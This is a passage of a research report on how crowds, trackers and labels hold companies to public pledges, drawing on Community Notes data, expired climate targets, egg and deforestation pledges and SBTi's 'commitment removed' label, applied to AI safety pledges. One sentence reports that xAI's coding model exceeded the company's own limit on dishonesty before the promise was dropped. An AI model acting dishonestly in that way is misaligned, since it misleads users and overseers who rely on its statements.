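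A large gap remains between 78% and the 32% in the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, which reports on research with two other American universities. Chuai and colleagues studied English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024, while the Rochester-led team studied two short periods, in mid-2024 and early 2025. Users may have cared less about notes on their posts as notes became more familiar. Chuai and colleagues also found more deletions where notes had higher scores, so an estimate based on notes further above the line will tend to be higher. Neither explanation is certain, and it seems safest to conclude that a public note makes deletion between a third and four-fifths more likely.

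*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, the Rochester-led team's paper, attributes the deletions mainly to users' concern for their reputation and to social pressure. Verified users were particularly quick to delete their posts.

### Why most notes never appear

Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9% of notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) put the share at about 10% and falling. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that more than 90% of 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 were never published.

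Many of those notes deserved to stay hidden because they were wrong, partisan or unnecessary, and volunteers often write several notes on a post that needs only one. But many others got too few ratings. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that met all the main model's conditions except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them had high enough approval and only needed more ratings of the same quality, which most would probably never get. Among the older notes in this group, 44.3% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

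Estimates of the delay depend on whether it is measured from the post's publication or the note's submission. Chuai and colleagues measured from the post's publication and found a median of 18.1 hours before a note appeared. The mean was 61.4 hours because a few notes took extremely long. Laprevotte gives a more recent average of 26 hours. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, measured from the note's submission and found a median of about six hours until X accepted or rejected it. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone has written a note.

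Organised groups can also get a note taken down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy by an account named Shadow of Ezra. A note refuting it earned a helpful rating in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status about a day later. Other raters might have brought it down anyway, but researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another.

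Requiring broad agreement makes it easier to block a note than to push a bad one through. When Laprevotte tested attacks on Community Notes, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could get only 4.0% of their targets published. X has evidently decided that showing a bad note is worse than hiding a good one. If a pledge tracker made the same choice, a company that wanted to hide a broken promise would benefit.

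Volunteers also depend on other people's research. A note is a few sentences with a link, and someone must already have established the facts it links to. How much of that research comes from professional fact-checkers is disputed. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites research that found only limited reliance on them. But volunteers can draw on a professional investigation without citing it, for example by citing a newspaper article that reported it.

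In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its outside fact-checkers in the United States with a system based on X's (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges 2026) reports that only 900 notes appeared in the first six months. Over a similar period in the European Union, Meta put fact-checkers' labels on about 35 million Facebook posts. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because one fact check can produce labels on many copies of the same claim. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, volunteers may have fewer investigations to link to.

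### AI note writers

Since 2025, X has let developers connect AI systems that write notes, which human volunteers rate like any others. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful and shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated helpful, among notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
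| Ratings used for each note shown | 304 | 908 |
| "Not helpful" ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% |

The first comparison is slightly unfair to people. AI accounts can only write notes calling a post misleading, while 17.6% of human notes defend or add context to a post the writer considers accurate. But even if none of those notes appeared, X would have shown only 10.8% of the other human notes, still far below the 18.0% for AI notes. AI writers also choose which posts to correct, and they may choose easier ones. R Street found that AI writers did better than people on every main topic, including politics, where X showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes.

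The AI notes did well because all of them included a source and raters were less likely to object that they were argumentative or speculative. Their sources were often news agencies and fact-checking organisations, such as Reuters, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact, while human volunteers most often linked to X itself or to a service that detects cryptocurrency scams. The AI systems therefore rely more visibly on professional work than the volunteers do.

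The most common complaint about AI-written notes was that they were unnecessary. In one case, the AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. An AI system that monitored companies' policy pages would probably make similar mistakes, such as correctly reporting that a sentence had disappeared from a page but missing that the company had moved it to another document.

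R Street also warns that a few operators, whose identities and models are mostly unknown, could write a large share of the notes people see. The problem would be worse with AI pledges, because the model drafting the notes could easily come from a company whose pledges are being checked. It would help to use models from several companies, record which model drafted each finding, and have a person check each one against the original document.

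### Notes on what companies say

Notes can appear on advertisements as well as ordinary posts, and volunteers have written them for ads by Apple, Samsung and Uber. Advertisements suit this kind of checking well because they make specific claims to the public, and customers may already know whether those claims are true.

Research on post authors suggests that companies would respond mainly out of embarrassment. Companies tend to have verified accounts with many followers, and according to the University of Rochester, verified users deleted their posts particularly quickly after a public note. But Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that a note cut reposts less for verified accounts (58.9%) than for others (73.8%). None of these studies looked at companies separately, and a company with a legal department and an advertising budget may behave differently from a person worried about looking foolish.

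Deletion is also a poor measure of success for pledges. Fewer people are misled when somebody deletes a false rumour, but a company that deletes a promise it has broken removes the evidence, and the note disappears with the post. A company could also delete an advertisement and repeat the claim on its website, where X's volunteers cannot attach notes. A crowd that checks pledges therefore needs to save the company's words elsewhere before publishing a finding about them.

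### How closely crowds match experts

In experiments, groups of ordinary people have judged news surprisingly well. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) showed 1,128 Americans the headlines and opening sentences of news articles, drawn from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had flagged for checking, and had three professional fact-checkers research the full articles. The average rating from a small crowd, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another. The fact-checkers often disagreed, so this is a less demanding standard than it sounds.

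Results from X are also encouraging. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But this doesn't show that volunteers could have worked out the science without published sources.

How closely a crowd agrees with experts also depends on the kind of expert. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment by Bhuiyan and colleagues (2020) on the credibility of climate science articles. The crowd's judgements were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of science experts. This makes sense because readers can see whether an article cites its sources and avoids sensational language, but they need specialist knowledge to see that it has misread a temperature record. System cards present the same difficulty. A lay reader can see that a system card is long, detailed and frank about limitations, but these qualities don't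 show that the company ran the right tests.

### Which checks on AI pledges suit a crowd

A crowd is most useful where the evidence is public and easy to recognise once somebody finds it. The checks that came up in earlier cases could be divided like this:

| Question about a pledge | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Has the company published the document it promised? | A crowd |
| Has the wording of a page changed? | A crowd with archived copies |
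| Does a system card lack a section that the company's framework mentions? | A crowd, with somebody to check the framework's exact wording |
| Does a phrase such as "where appropriate and practicable" excuse the omission? | Lawyers and policy specialists; a crowd can show whether the reading is widely shared |
| Do test results show that a model crossed a danger threshold? | Specialists in the relevant danger |
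| Do only the right staff have access to the model weights? | An auditor or investigator with access to the company |

For the first three questions, volunteers help mainly by searching, and voting adds very little. If 99 volunteers fail to find a safety framework and one posts a working link to it, the framework exists. A tracker should accept that link over the 99 failed searches once somebody has opened it and confirmed what it is. X's rule would work badly here because the link would have to wait for dozens of ratings.

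This sort of searching would fix a weakness in scorecards. Wang and colleagues may have given some zeros only because nobody found the relevant documents. Volunteers could check the zeros one at a time and submit any documents that were missed.

Several failed searches are also better evidence than one that a document doesn't exist. If each volunteer has a 70% chance of finding a document that exists, and they search independently, the chance that five volunteers all miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The real chance is higher, since they will probably use the same search engines and give up in the same places. A tracker can reduce this problem by giving volunteers different starting points, such as the company's site, an archive and the references in the company's system cards.

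Edited pages are similar. When software flags a sentence as changed, volunteers can open the live page and look for the sentence elsewhere, which would catch most false alarms caused by redesigned sites and hidden panels. This requires no knowledge of AI. Deciding whether "we aim to publish" is a weaker promise than "we will publish" takes some judgement, but most careful readers could do it.

Bridging could help with questions of interpretation, where people's sympathies may influence how they read a text. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's safeguards table would be more convincing if people who usually side with OpenAI read it the same way. Their agreement wouldn't settle what OpenAI meant or what a court would decide.

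However, the algorithm would be hard to run on such a small subject. X can infer viewpoints because it has about 1.5 million raters and 3 million notes. It ignores raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five. If a tracker wanted crowd ratings on all 480 of Wang and colleagues' judgements, and each needed 36 ratings, as note B did, it would need 17,280 ratings, or 864 volunteers doing 20 each. A popular project might manage this once, but it would have to repeat the work whenever companies revised their policies.

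The software would also need to measure the right kind of disagreement among raters. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters differed not only from left to right but also on a second scale, which the researchers interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those close to neutral on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. The researchers acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful.

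People who argue about AI pledges may divide along other lines, such as how far they trust AI companies or how dangerous they think the technology is. Agreement between left and right would mean little if everyone who agreed already distrusted the companies. A tracker that used bridging would do better to recruit people with known and different positions on AI, including some who work in the industry, and ask them to declare their employers. Otherwise a company with thousands of staff could get them to vote down an unwelcome finding.

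The delays that hurt Community Notes matter much less when checking pledges. A misleading post does most of its damage within hours, but a missing safety document is still worth reporting a week later. Volunteers need to save pages quickly, but they can take days to agree on what the pages show.

Checking technical thresholds takes specialist knowledge and often unpublished evidence. Anyone could see that xAI's coding model was over the company's own limit on dishonesty, but it is much harder to judge whether a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Checkers would need to know which steps are difficult and see test questions that companies have good reason to keep secret. Volunteers with programming skills could rerun some public tests on released models and report results that don't match the company's, but they couldn't test versions that the company never released.

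Adding more outsiders doesn't help check promises about conduct inside a company. If a thousand volunteers read a company's statement that only a few employees can access the model weights, that statement is still their only evidence. A crowd's verdict could even do harm, because a finding endorsed by a thousand people looks much better supported than it is. One employee with access logs could settle the question, and volunteers could help by checking whether the details that employee makes public fit the company's earlier statements.

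## What became of corporate climate and social targets once their deadlines passed?

Most AI safety pledges are too recent for anyone to know how well companies will keep them over a decade. Corporate climate targets are older and usually specify a number and a year, and many of them ended in 2020. In the main study of those targets, about three in five companies reported meeting their targets and one in twelve reported a miss. Almost a third stopped reporting on the target before the final result was due. The study detected no penalty for the companies that missed.

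Food companies kept most of their early promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, but promises to end deforestation by 2020 largely failed.

### Missed targets and vanished targets

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied the 2020 targets in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, using data from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which surveys companies about their emissions and climate plans. Its questionnaire asks whether a company had an emissions target that year and, if so, what the target covers, when it ends and how much of it the company has completed. The researchers could therefore follow a single target from year to year.

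The study left out minor targets, keeping only those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions in scope 1 (from its own operations) or scope 2 (from producing the energy it buys). This left 1,041 companies, whose own operations produced roughly 5% of the world's emissions in 2020. On average, their targets called for a cut of about 24%.

The researchers then sorted the targets by what each company last reported:

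- **Achieved:** the company's latest report on the target gave progress of 100% or the status "achieved".
- **Failed:** the company was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not reached it.
- **Disappeared:** the company last reported on the target before 2021, when it was still incomplete, but went on answering CDP's questionnaire.

A company in the third group might announce a 2020 target in 2016, report progress in 2017 and 2018, and stop mentioning the target from 2019 onward. Jiang and colleagues excluded companies that stopped responding to CDP altogether, since they probably stopped because of an unrelated business event.

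They found that 633 companies (60.8%) achieved their targets, 88 (8.5%) failed and 320 (30.7%) had targets that disappeared. The success rate depends heavily on how one counts the last group:

| Treatment of the 320 vanished targets | Companies that succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| Count them all as failures | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |
| Estimate how many companies reached the target anyway | About 751 of 1,041 | 72% |

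The third row is a rough estimate. Some of the 320 companies had absolute targets, which limit total emissions, and still disclosed their 2020 emissions. Jiang and colleagues found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed their targets. The estimate applies that share to all 320, although the others had intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of output or sales, and may have missed theirs at a higher or lower rate.

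A target that disappears has often been missed, but not always. Some companies replaced a 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its 2020 target in its 2020 financial statements. It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. A reader who saw only the new targets might have thought the airline had become more ambitious, without learning whether it had met the old one.

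The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020. Companies whose targets later disappeared were also more likely to have fallen behind schedule in earlier years. The pattern varied by industry. About 39% of energy companies had targets that disappeared, while only two energy companies reported a failure.

The figure of 320 could be too low or too high. A company that achieved one target and dropped another counts as a success, so the 633 successes include some companies that dropped a target. A target that vanished from a company's answers to CDP may also have survived elsewhere. The researchers read the sustainability reports of the companies that missed their targets but not those of the other 953, so a few of the 320 may have published a result that the researchers didn't see.

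AI companies can also remove a promise after breaking it, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty. Anyone who compares xAI's newest model with its newest framework will find no breach, so a tracker needs to keep a row for every old promise, including those the company no longer mentions.

### What a missed target cost

Few people would have known that 88 companies missed their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these companies, and 26 of the reports acknowledged the miss. Only 16 of those used plain words such as "failed" or "missed"; in the other 10, readers had to compare the target with the result themselves. Twelve companies in the whole study issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets.

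The news media covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, all of which had already admitted the miss in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the vanished targets. News articles covered only 48 of the 633 successes.

Jiang and colleagues first looked at share prices to find out whether failure had consequences. They calculated abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain or loss that wider market movements don't explain. They measured these returns over the three days around each occasion when investors could have learned the result: CDP's release of its data on 11 October 2021, the publication of a company's sustainability report, and any news coverage. Neither prices nor trading volumes reacted significantly to a failure.

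They then tested three slower kinds of consequence. They used difference-in-differences, as researchers did with Community Notes, to compare how failed and successful companies changed between earlier years and 2021:

| Possible consequence | Measure | Result for failed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Worse press | Scores from 0 to 100 for the tone of environmental news | No significant fall |
| Lower environmental ratings | Scores from two rating agencies, MSCI and Refinitiv | No significant fall |
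| Pressure from shareholders | Environmental proposals at American companies' annual meetings | No significant rise |

Jiang and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for this and found that none accounted for the results. Investors might have reacted years earlier, when a company first fell behind, or forgiven a miss because the target was very ambitious, because of the pandemic, or because emissions matter little in that industry. The one exception was that companies that missed unambitious targets got significantly lower environmental scores from MSCI. That would be a sensible way to rate companies, but with so many tests, one such result could also be chance.

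FedEx and Kraft Heinz did seem to suffer after news headlines mentioned their failures. Over the following ten trading days or so, FedEx's shares returned 4.2% less than expected from the market's movements, and Kraft Heinz's returned 5.8% less. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove very little, since large companies' shares move by that much for many reasons. But if publicity does hurt, it hurts the companies that admit a miss, because reporters relied on those admissions to find the story, and it spares the companies that keep quiet. Watchdogs that rely on AI companies' own disclosures likewise risk exposing the companies that admit a miss and overlooking those that don't.

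Admitting failure can also help others. FedEx explained that it couldn't get enough sustainable aviation fuel, and trade publications then wrote about the shortage. Other companies with similar targets could learn from that coverage.

### Why announcing a target paid

After companies announced their 2020 targets, the long-term tone of their environmental news coverage improved, as did their environmental scores from both rating agencies. Missing a target brought no measurable penalty. Jiang and colleagues think the agencies and the media look at whether a target exists but not at its outcome.

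The difference in publicity probably explains some of this. News media covered the announcements of 89 companies but the final results of only 51. A company announces a target with a press release on a day it chooses, but it doesn't have to publish the result on any particular day, and if it missed the target it has reason not to draw attention to it. By then it may also have a new target for 2030, which a rater that checks only whether a company has a target would count in its favour. Jiang and colleagues suggest fixed dates for publishing results, like those for earnings announcements, so that reporters know when to look.

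Share prices didn't rise significantly when companies announced targets, but this test covered only 90 companies. *Corporate Green Pledges*, which used language models to find American companies' announcements in news articles, found instead that pledges significantly raised share prices and that companies tended to cut their emissions substantially afterwards. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most companies in the first study reported meeting their targets, and investors can reasonably welcome a pledge that will probably be kept. However, investors rarely find out which companies missed their targets.

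### How far to trust these results

The results rest on what companies reported about themselves. Jiang and colleagues checked that companies with failed targets had cut their emissions less than successful ones, but they used the companies' own figures for this too. *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations* found that 59% of public companies' self-reported emissions were later revised. The companies had understated their emissions more often than they had overstated them, and by more than twice as much in total. Some of the 633 successes might therefore become failures if recalculated with corrected figures.

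With only 88 failures, the study could also easily miss a modest fall in ratings amid the ordinary variation between companies, so it is better evidence against a large, general penalty than against a slight one. Its comparison ends in 2021, the year the results came out, so it would have missed any cut a rating agency made in 2022 or later.

The companies in the sample also had higher market values and better environmental records than others that responded to CDP, and they had chosen to set targets. CDP's incomplete coverage is another concern, though mainly for later research. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) compared CDP's data with what American listed companies had published elsewhere. By 2023, CDP's data left out 58% of the companies known to have targets, but in the early 2010s, when many 2020 targets were new,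 it covered a large share of the companies that had targets then.

Finally, a company can meet a target for reasons unrelated to its promise. Its emissions fall if it sells a factory or if the local power grid gets cleaner, and a carbon tax may force it to make cuts whether or not it had promised them. A record of kept promises therefore shows that companies met their targets, but not that they did so because of the promises.

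### Following targets before they expire

A study of expired targets comes too late to influence the companies in it, but several ongoing projects track targets that are still in force. The newest, by Aldy and colleagues, is a database of the targets that 2,986 American listed companies published between 2000 and 2024. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 83% of the companies that had announced an emissions target revised it before its final year. About 42% of the revisions made the target less ambitious, 15% made it more ambitious and the rest left its ambition unchanged.

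Some revisions are reasonable, for instance after a merger, but others nearly cancel the promise. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* (2025) lists several that are unrelated to emissions. Unilever replaced its goal of halving its use of new plastic by 2025 with a 30% cut by 2026, and PepsiCo cancelled a 2030 target for reusable packaging. The Brazilian meat company JBS went further and described its pledge to reach net zero by 2040 as "never a promise".

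Aldy and colleagues built their database in a way worth copying. Research assistants searched each company's annual reports, regulatory filings and sustainability reports, and for some companies two assistants worked separately and then reconciled their entries. A quality controller checked every company, including those for which the assistants had found nothing. The team then had language models build a second database from the same kinds of documents and investigated every difference between the two. Finally, they emailed each company its own entries and asked for corrections. Wang and colleagues seem to have skipped this last step when they scored the White House commitments.

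They also tested whether press coverage could replace this work. A language model searched three large American news publications for articles about the same companies and identified 27 with emissions targets. The documents revealed targets at another 301 companies that appeared in those articles, so a tracker that relied on the news would have missed more than nine in ten of the companies with targets.

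Net Zero Tracker covers more of the world in less detail. It follows pledges to reach net zero, the point at which a company or country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. Four research and policy organisations run it, including the University of Oxford's net-zero programme and NewClimate Institute, a German think tank. Hundreds of volunteers help collect the data, and two foundations pay for the project, according to *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025). A central team manages the validation of the data, so the project is a working example of volunteers and specialists tracking pledges together.

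Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026*, published in November 2026, covers 1,957 of the world's largest listed companies. Of these, 1,246 (64%) had net-zero targets. Among those with targets, 78% had a plan for meeting them, up from 69% a year earlier. But only 11% met all seven of the project's minimum criteria, up from 7%. The criteria include interim targets, coverage of all emissions, openness about the use of carbon credits, and regular progress reports.

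Most net-zero targets fall due decades from now, so the project can't determine whether companies will keep them, but it can check whether a target has the features needed to judge it later. SaferAI similarly grades the text of AI companies' safety frameworks.

Headline figures can also omit changes in the details. Net Zero Tracker found that 92% of the governments and companies it follows had the same or a similar target status as in 2025, which seems much more stable than the finding that 83% of American companies revised an emissions target. Both can be right, because a company can keep its net-zero target while weakening an interim goal, leaving out some of its emissions or turning a commitment into an aspiration. The 83% also covers revisions over many years rather than one.

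Net Zero Tracker has begun to look for these quieter changes. Among the 50 largest listed companies, it found that more had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them. Most of the weakening had happened since 2024, especially at oil and gas companies and financial institutions. The project plans to release a public tool in early 2027 for following such changes. In July 2026, it released a historical record of targets going back to 2015, so researchers can see what a company used to promise.

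By contrast, NewClimate Institute studies a few companies closely. With Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, it publishes the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which has covered 55 companies in 15 sectors over four editions, according to *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026). The monitor gives separate grades for transparency and integrity. Transparency is whether a company publishes enough for outsiders to understand its approach, and integrity is roughly whether that approach is any good. Grading them separately avoids the main weakness of the White House scorecard, where a zero could mean either that a company had disclosed nothing or that it had done nothing.

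The 2025 edition assessed 20 very large companies in technology, fashion, food and car making. Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy report* (2025) reported that none received even the middle grade. A company with a target and a plan can therefore look fine in a broad database but do badly once specialists read the plan.

### Do the monitors and raters agree?

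Assessors of corporate climate targets often disagree, partly because they measure different things. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* points out that many of the companies the institute has criticised for plans that don't fit a 1.5°C limit on warming had targets validated by the Science Based Targets initiative. A validator can approve a target as ambitious enough while a critic objects to how the company means to reach it. If Net Zero Tracker and NewClimate Institute's own monitor agreed, that would be weak confirmation, because the institute helps run both.

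Commercial raters of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance disagree even when they try to measure much the same thing. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon 2022) compared six raters and found that the correlations between pairs averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to raters measuring the same attribute differently, for instance by using different indicators for how well a company treats its workers. Another 38% came from including different attributes and 6% from giving them different weights.

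The AI scorecards looked more consistent than this, but the closest comparison of two covered only eight companies, some of which differ widely in how much they publish. If AI scorecards come to cover dozens of similar companies, their makers should expect more disagreement, mostly over what counts as evidence.

*The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), from the research institute IIASA, reports that accounting choices alone can change a company's reported emissions by a factor of about two, enough to make the same company look like a leader or a laggard. AI companies have similar freedom in deciding how to test a model, and there is less agreement on testing methods than on emissions accounting.

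### Eggs and forests

Two campaigns unrelated to emissions also produced pledges with deadlines. In one, animal-protection groups persuaded restaurants, hotels and food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups that tracks the pledges, reported in 2023 that companies had fulfilled 89% of those due by the end of 2022.

That count came before 2025, the deadline many American companies had chosen. Some of them met their targets. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch its American restaurants to cage-free eggs within ten years and announced in early 2024 that it had finished. But the supermarket chain Kroger replaced its goal of 100% by 2025 with one of about 70% by 2030.

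Another group, Compassion in World Farming, publishes a tracker, EggTrack, that also lists companies that have not reported any progress. This puts some pressure on companies that would rather say nothing. Including them also affects the overall figures, as it did with the emissions targets that disappeared.

Zero-deforestation pledges went much worse. In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large manufacturers and retailers, resolved to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020, and many companies made their own promises. The Forest 500, a project of the British nonprofit Global Canopy, tracks the companies with the most influence over tropical forests. It uses only public information to grade companies on the strength of their commitments and their reports on carrying them out. In 2019 Global Canopy warned that companies would miss the 2020 deadline. Around the deadline, about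 two in five of the companies it assessed had no deforestation commitment.

A company could miss its target and still make a lot of progress. Nestlé had promised to remove deforestation from its supply chains by 2020, and at the end of that year it reported that it had done so for about 90% of its main ingredients. A tracker that recorded only "met" or "missed" would put Nestlé in the same category as a company that had done nothing.

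The three kinds of pledge differ in several ways that might explain their results:

| | Cage-free eggs | Emissions targets | Zero deforestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company has to do | Buy one product from a different kind of farm | Change how it uses energy across its operations | Know and control where its palm oil, soy, beef and timber come from |
| Evidence that it did | Purchase records and suppliers' certificates | The company's own emissions accounts | The origin of each shipment, often through several traders |
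| Who was watching at the deadline | Groups that had campaigned for the pledge | Hardly anyone, judging by the news coverage | Global Canopy and environmental campaigners |
| Outcome | 89% fulfilled, for pledges due by 2022 | 61% achieved, 9% missed, 31% vanished, for 2020 targets | Companies broadly missed the 2020 deadline |

The simplicity of the task seems the most plausible explanation. A restaurant chain knows whether it has changed its egg supplier, but a chocolate maker may not know which plantation its palm oil came from. A fixed date can't be enough, since all three kinds of pledge had one. Nor can pressure from campaigners, since environmental groups were also ready to name companies that failed on deforestation. Campaigners may still help where the task is simple, since they can check on a company the day its pledge falls due and show its customers if it hasn't delivered.

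None of this proves what caused the difference. Some American states have banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies had to switch anyway. Companies that chose early deadlines for eggs may also have been the ones that could change suppliers cheaply. The organisations counted the results by different rules, and one of them, the Open Wing Alliance, is measuring the success of its own campaigns.

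Publishing a safety framework is the AI pledge most like switching egg suppliers, because it is one definite act that outsiders can see. Even so, the Midas Project found that most companies fell short of what they had promised in Seoul. Keeping model weights secure is more like ending deforestation, because it depends on many people doing many things correctly, mostly out of public view.

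## Did publicly marking lapsed Science Based Targets commitments change what companies did?

Almost a third of the companies with 2020 climate targets stopped reporting on them, and hardly anyone noticed. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether companies' climate targets are ambitious enough, used to make it just as easy to drop a promise to set a target. If a company missed the deadline, SBTi deleted the promise from its public list. Since 2023, SBTi has kept such companies on the list with the label "commitment removed".

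SBTi's public label exposed hundreds of lapsed commitments, and some companies complained about it. It is unclear whether the label led many companies to set the targets they had promised, because the evidence includes no comparison between the companies SBTi labelled and those it had quietly deleted.

### How a company gets onto the list

CDP, the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and WWF set up the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) in 2015. It is now a separate charity that writes the rules for what counts as a science-based target. Its subsidiary, SBTi Services, checks companies' targets against those rules.

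A company usually starts by committing in writing to set a target. It then has 24 months to submit one. SBTi Services either returns the target with comments or approves it, in which case SBTi's online dashboard lists the company as "targets set". Companies can also skip the commitment and submit a target directly.

The two main kinds of target are near-term targets, which have usually covered the next five to ten years, and net-zero targets, which run to 2050 at the latest. A company can therefore have an approved near-term target and an unfulfilled promise to set a net-zero one.

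Committing requires almost nothing of a company and immediately puts its name on a respected list. SBTi concedes in *What's in a commitment?* that "commitments without action could amount to empty promises".

### From deletion to a label

For years SBTi was lenient with companies that missed their deadlines. Under its 2018 rules, it could extend the deadline for a company that showed "good faith". SBTi's *Protocol to manage expired commitments* (2018) barred deleted companies from committing again but encouraged them to submit targets. Neither SBTi's dashboard nor its downloadable spreadsheet kept any record of the deleted companies.

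SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022) announced the end of both silent deletion and case-by-case extensions. The change took effect in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2022 | SBTi announced the new policy |
| 31 January 2023 | The policy took effect, and companies lost the option of withdrawing without a label |
| 31 July 2023 | Final deadline for companies whose 24 months had run out before the policy began |
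| 3 August 2023 | SBTi began labelling the companies that had missed the July deadline |
| 31 January 2024 | Deadline for net-zero promises made in Business Ambition for 1.5°C, a recruitment campaign that ran from 2019 to 2021 |
| 7 March 2024 | SBTi labelled 239 companies from that campaign for missing the January deadline |

The label lasts only until SBTi Services approves a target. The company's status then changes to "targets set", so a company that finished two years late looks the same as one that finished on time.

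### Why this is close to an experiment

An ideal test of public marking would randomly label half of the companies that had missed a deadline and delete the entries of the rest. SBTi's change of policy accidentally created a similar comparison. It usually deleted the entries of companies whose time ran out in 2021, but labeled those whose time ran out in late 2023. Most of the labeled companies had committed before SBTi announced the label, so they can't have chosen their dates to avoid it. If they later set targets more often than the deleted companies did, the label might be the reason.

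The comparison would still not isolate the effect of the label. SBTi stopped granting extensions when it introduced the label, so any change in behavior could also reflect the firm deadline. Companies could withdraw quietly during the three months before the policy began, and those most worried about embarrassment had the most reason to do so. SBTi also changed its technical requirements in the same period.

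*A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) assembles the data for such a comparison. SBTi publishes no history of its dashboard and didn't answer a request for old data, so Kaspereit rebuilt the history from the Wayback Machine. Only 1,379 of the 3,620 dashboard captures contained the table of companies, probably because the crawler often saved the page before the table had loaded. Kaspereit then matched the names with a financial database and followed 8,298 companies month by month from September 2015 to September 2024.

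Matching the names took a lot of work because companies sometimes commit under a brand or through a subsidiary. Kaspereit also searched for news and sustainability reports about companies that had disappeared, to find out whether they had dropped their promises, merged or gone bankrupt. Some of the reports described a company's targets as aligned with SBTi's guidelines without mentioning that SBTi had never approved them.

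The dataset shows when the labels appeared. These are running totals for the companies that had revenue data:

| Month | Near-term commitments labelled | Long-term commitments labelled |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 35 | 0 |
| December 2023 | 114 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 208 | 245 |
| September 2024 | 333 | 296 |

Some of these dates are probably late. Rives (2023), reporting for S&P Global, counted 121 labelled companies on 7 August 2023, four months before Kaspereit's total passed 100. Kaspereit also found that almost no new companies joined between July and November 2023, and wondered whether SBTi had paused adding them. A shortage of usable captures in those months would explain both the discrepancy with Rives's count and the apparent pause.

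Few companies seem to have used the quiet exit. The number of near-term commitments that had quietly disappeared rose from 68 to 79 in February 2023, just after the exit closed. Large companies were more likely to be labelled. By September 2024, labelled companies made up more than a tenth of the market value of all the listed companies that had ever joined, but a considerably smaller share of the number of companies.

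Kaspereit doesn't test whether the label changed what companies did. Kaspereit offers the data as a starting point for that research but can't publish them because of the financial database's licence. Outsiders will also struggle to extend the data, because in June 2024 SBTi added a test to the dashboard that blocks automated visitors, including the Wayback Machine's crawler. Kaspereit has downloaded the spreadsheet every week since then. Wikirate's *Reason for target extension or removal* is another outside copy and includes the reason SBTi recorded for each removal.

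### Did companies hurry to avoid the label?

SBTi believes the label works, and in July 2023 its *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023) called it "a major disincentive for companies to make commitments without taking action". SBTi's best evidence comes from the Business Ambition campaign, which 1,045 companies joined. *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024) reports that 9% of them submitted their targets in the last three months before the January 2024 deadline. SBTi describes this as an increase and thinks the deadline and repeated reminders may have caused it.

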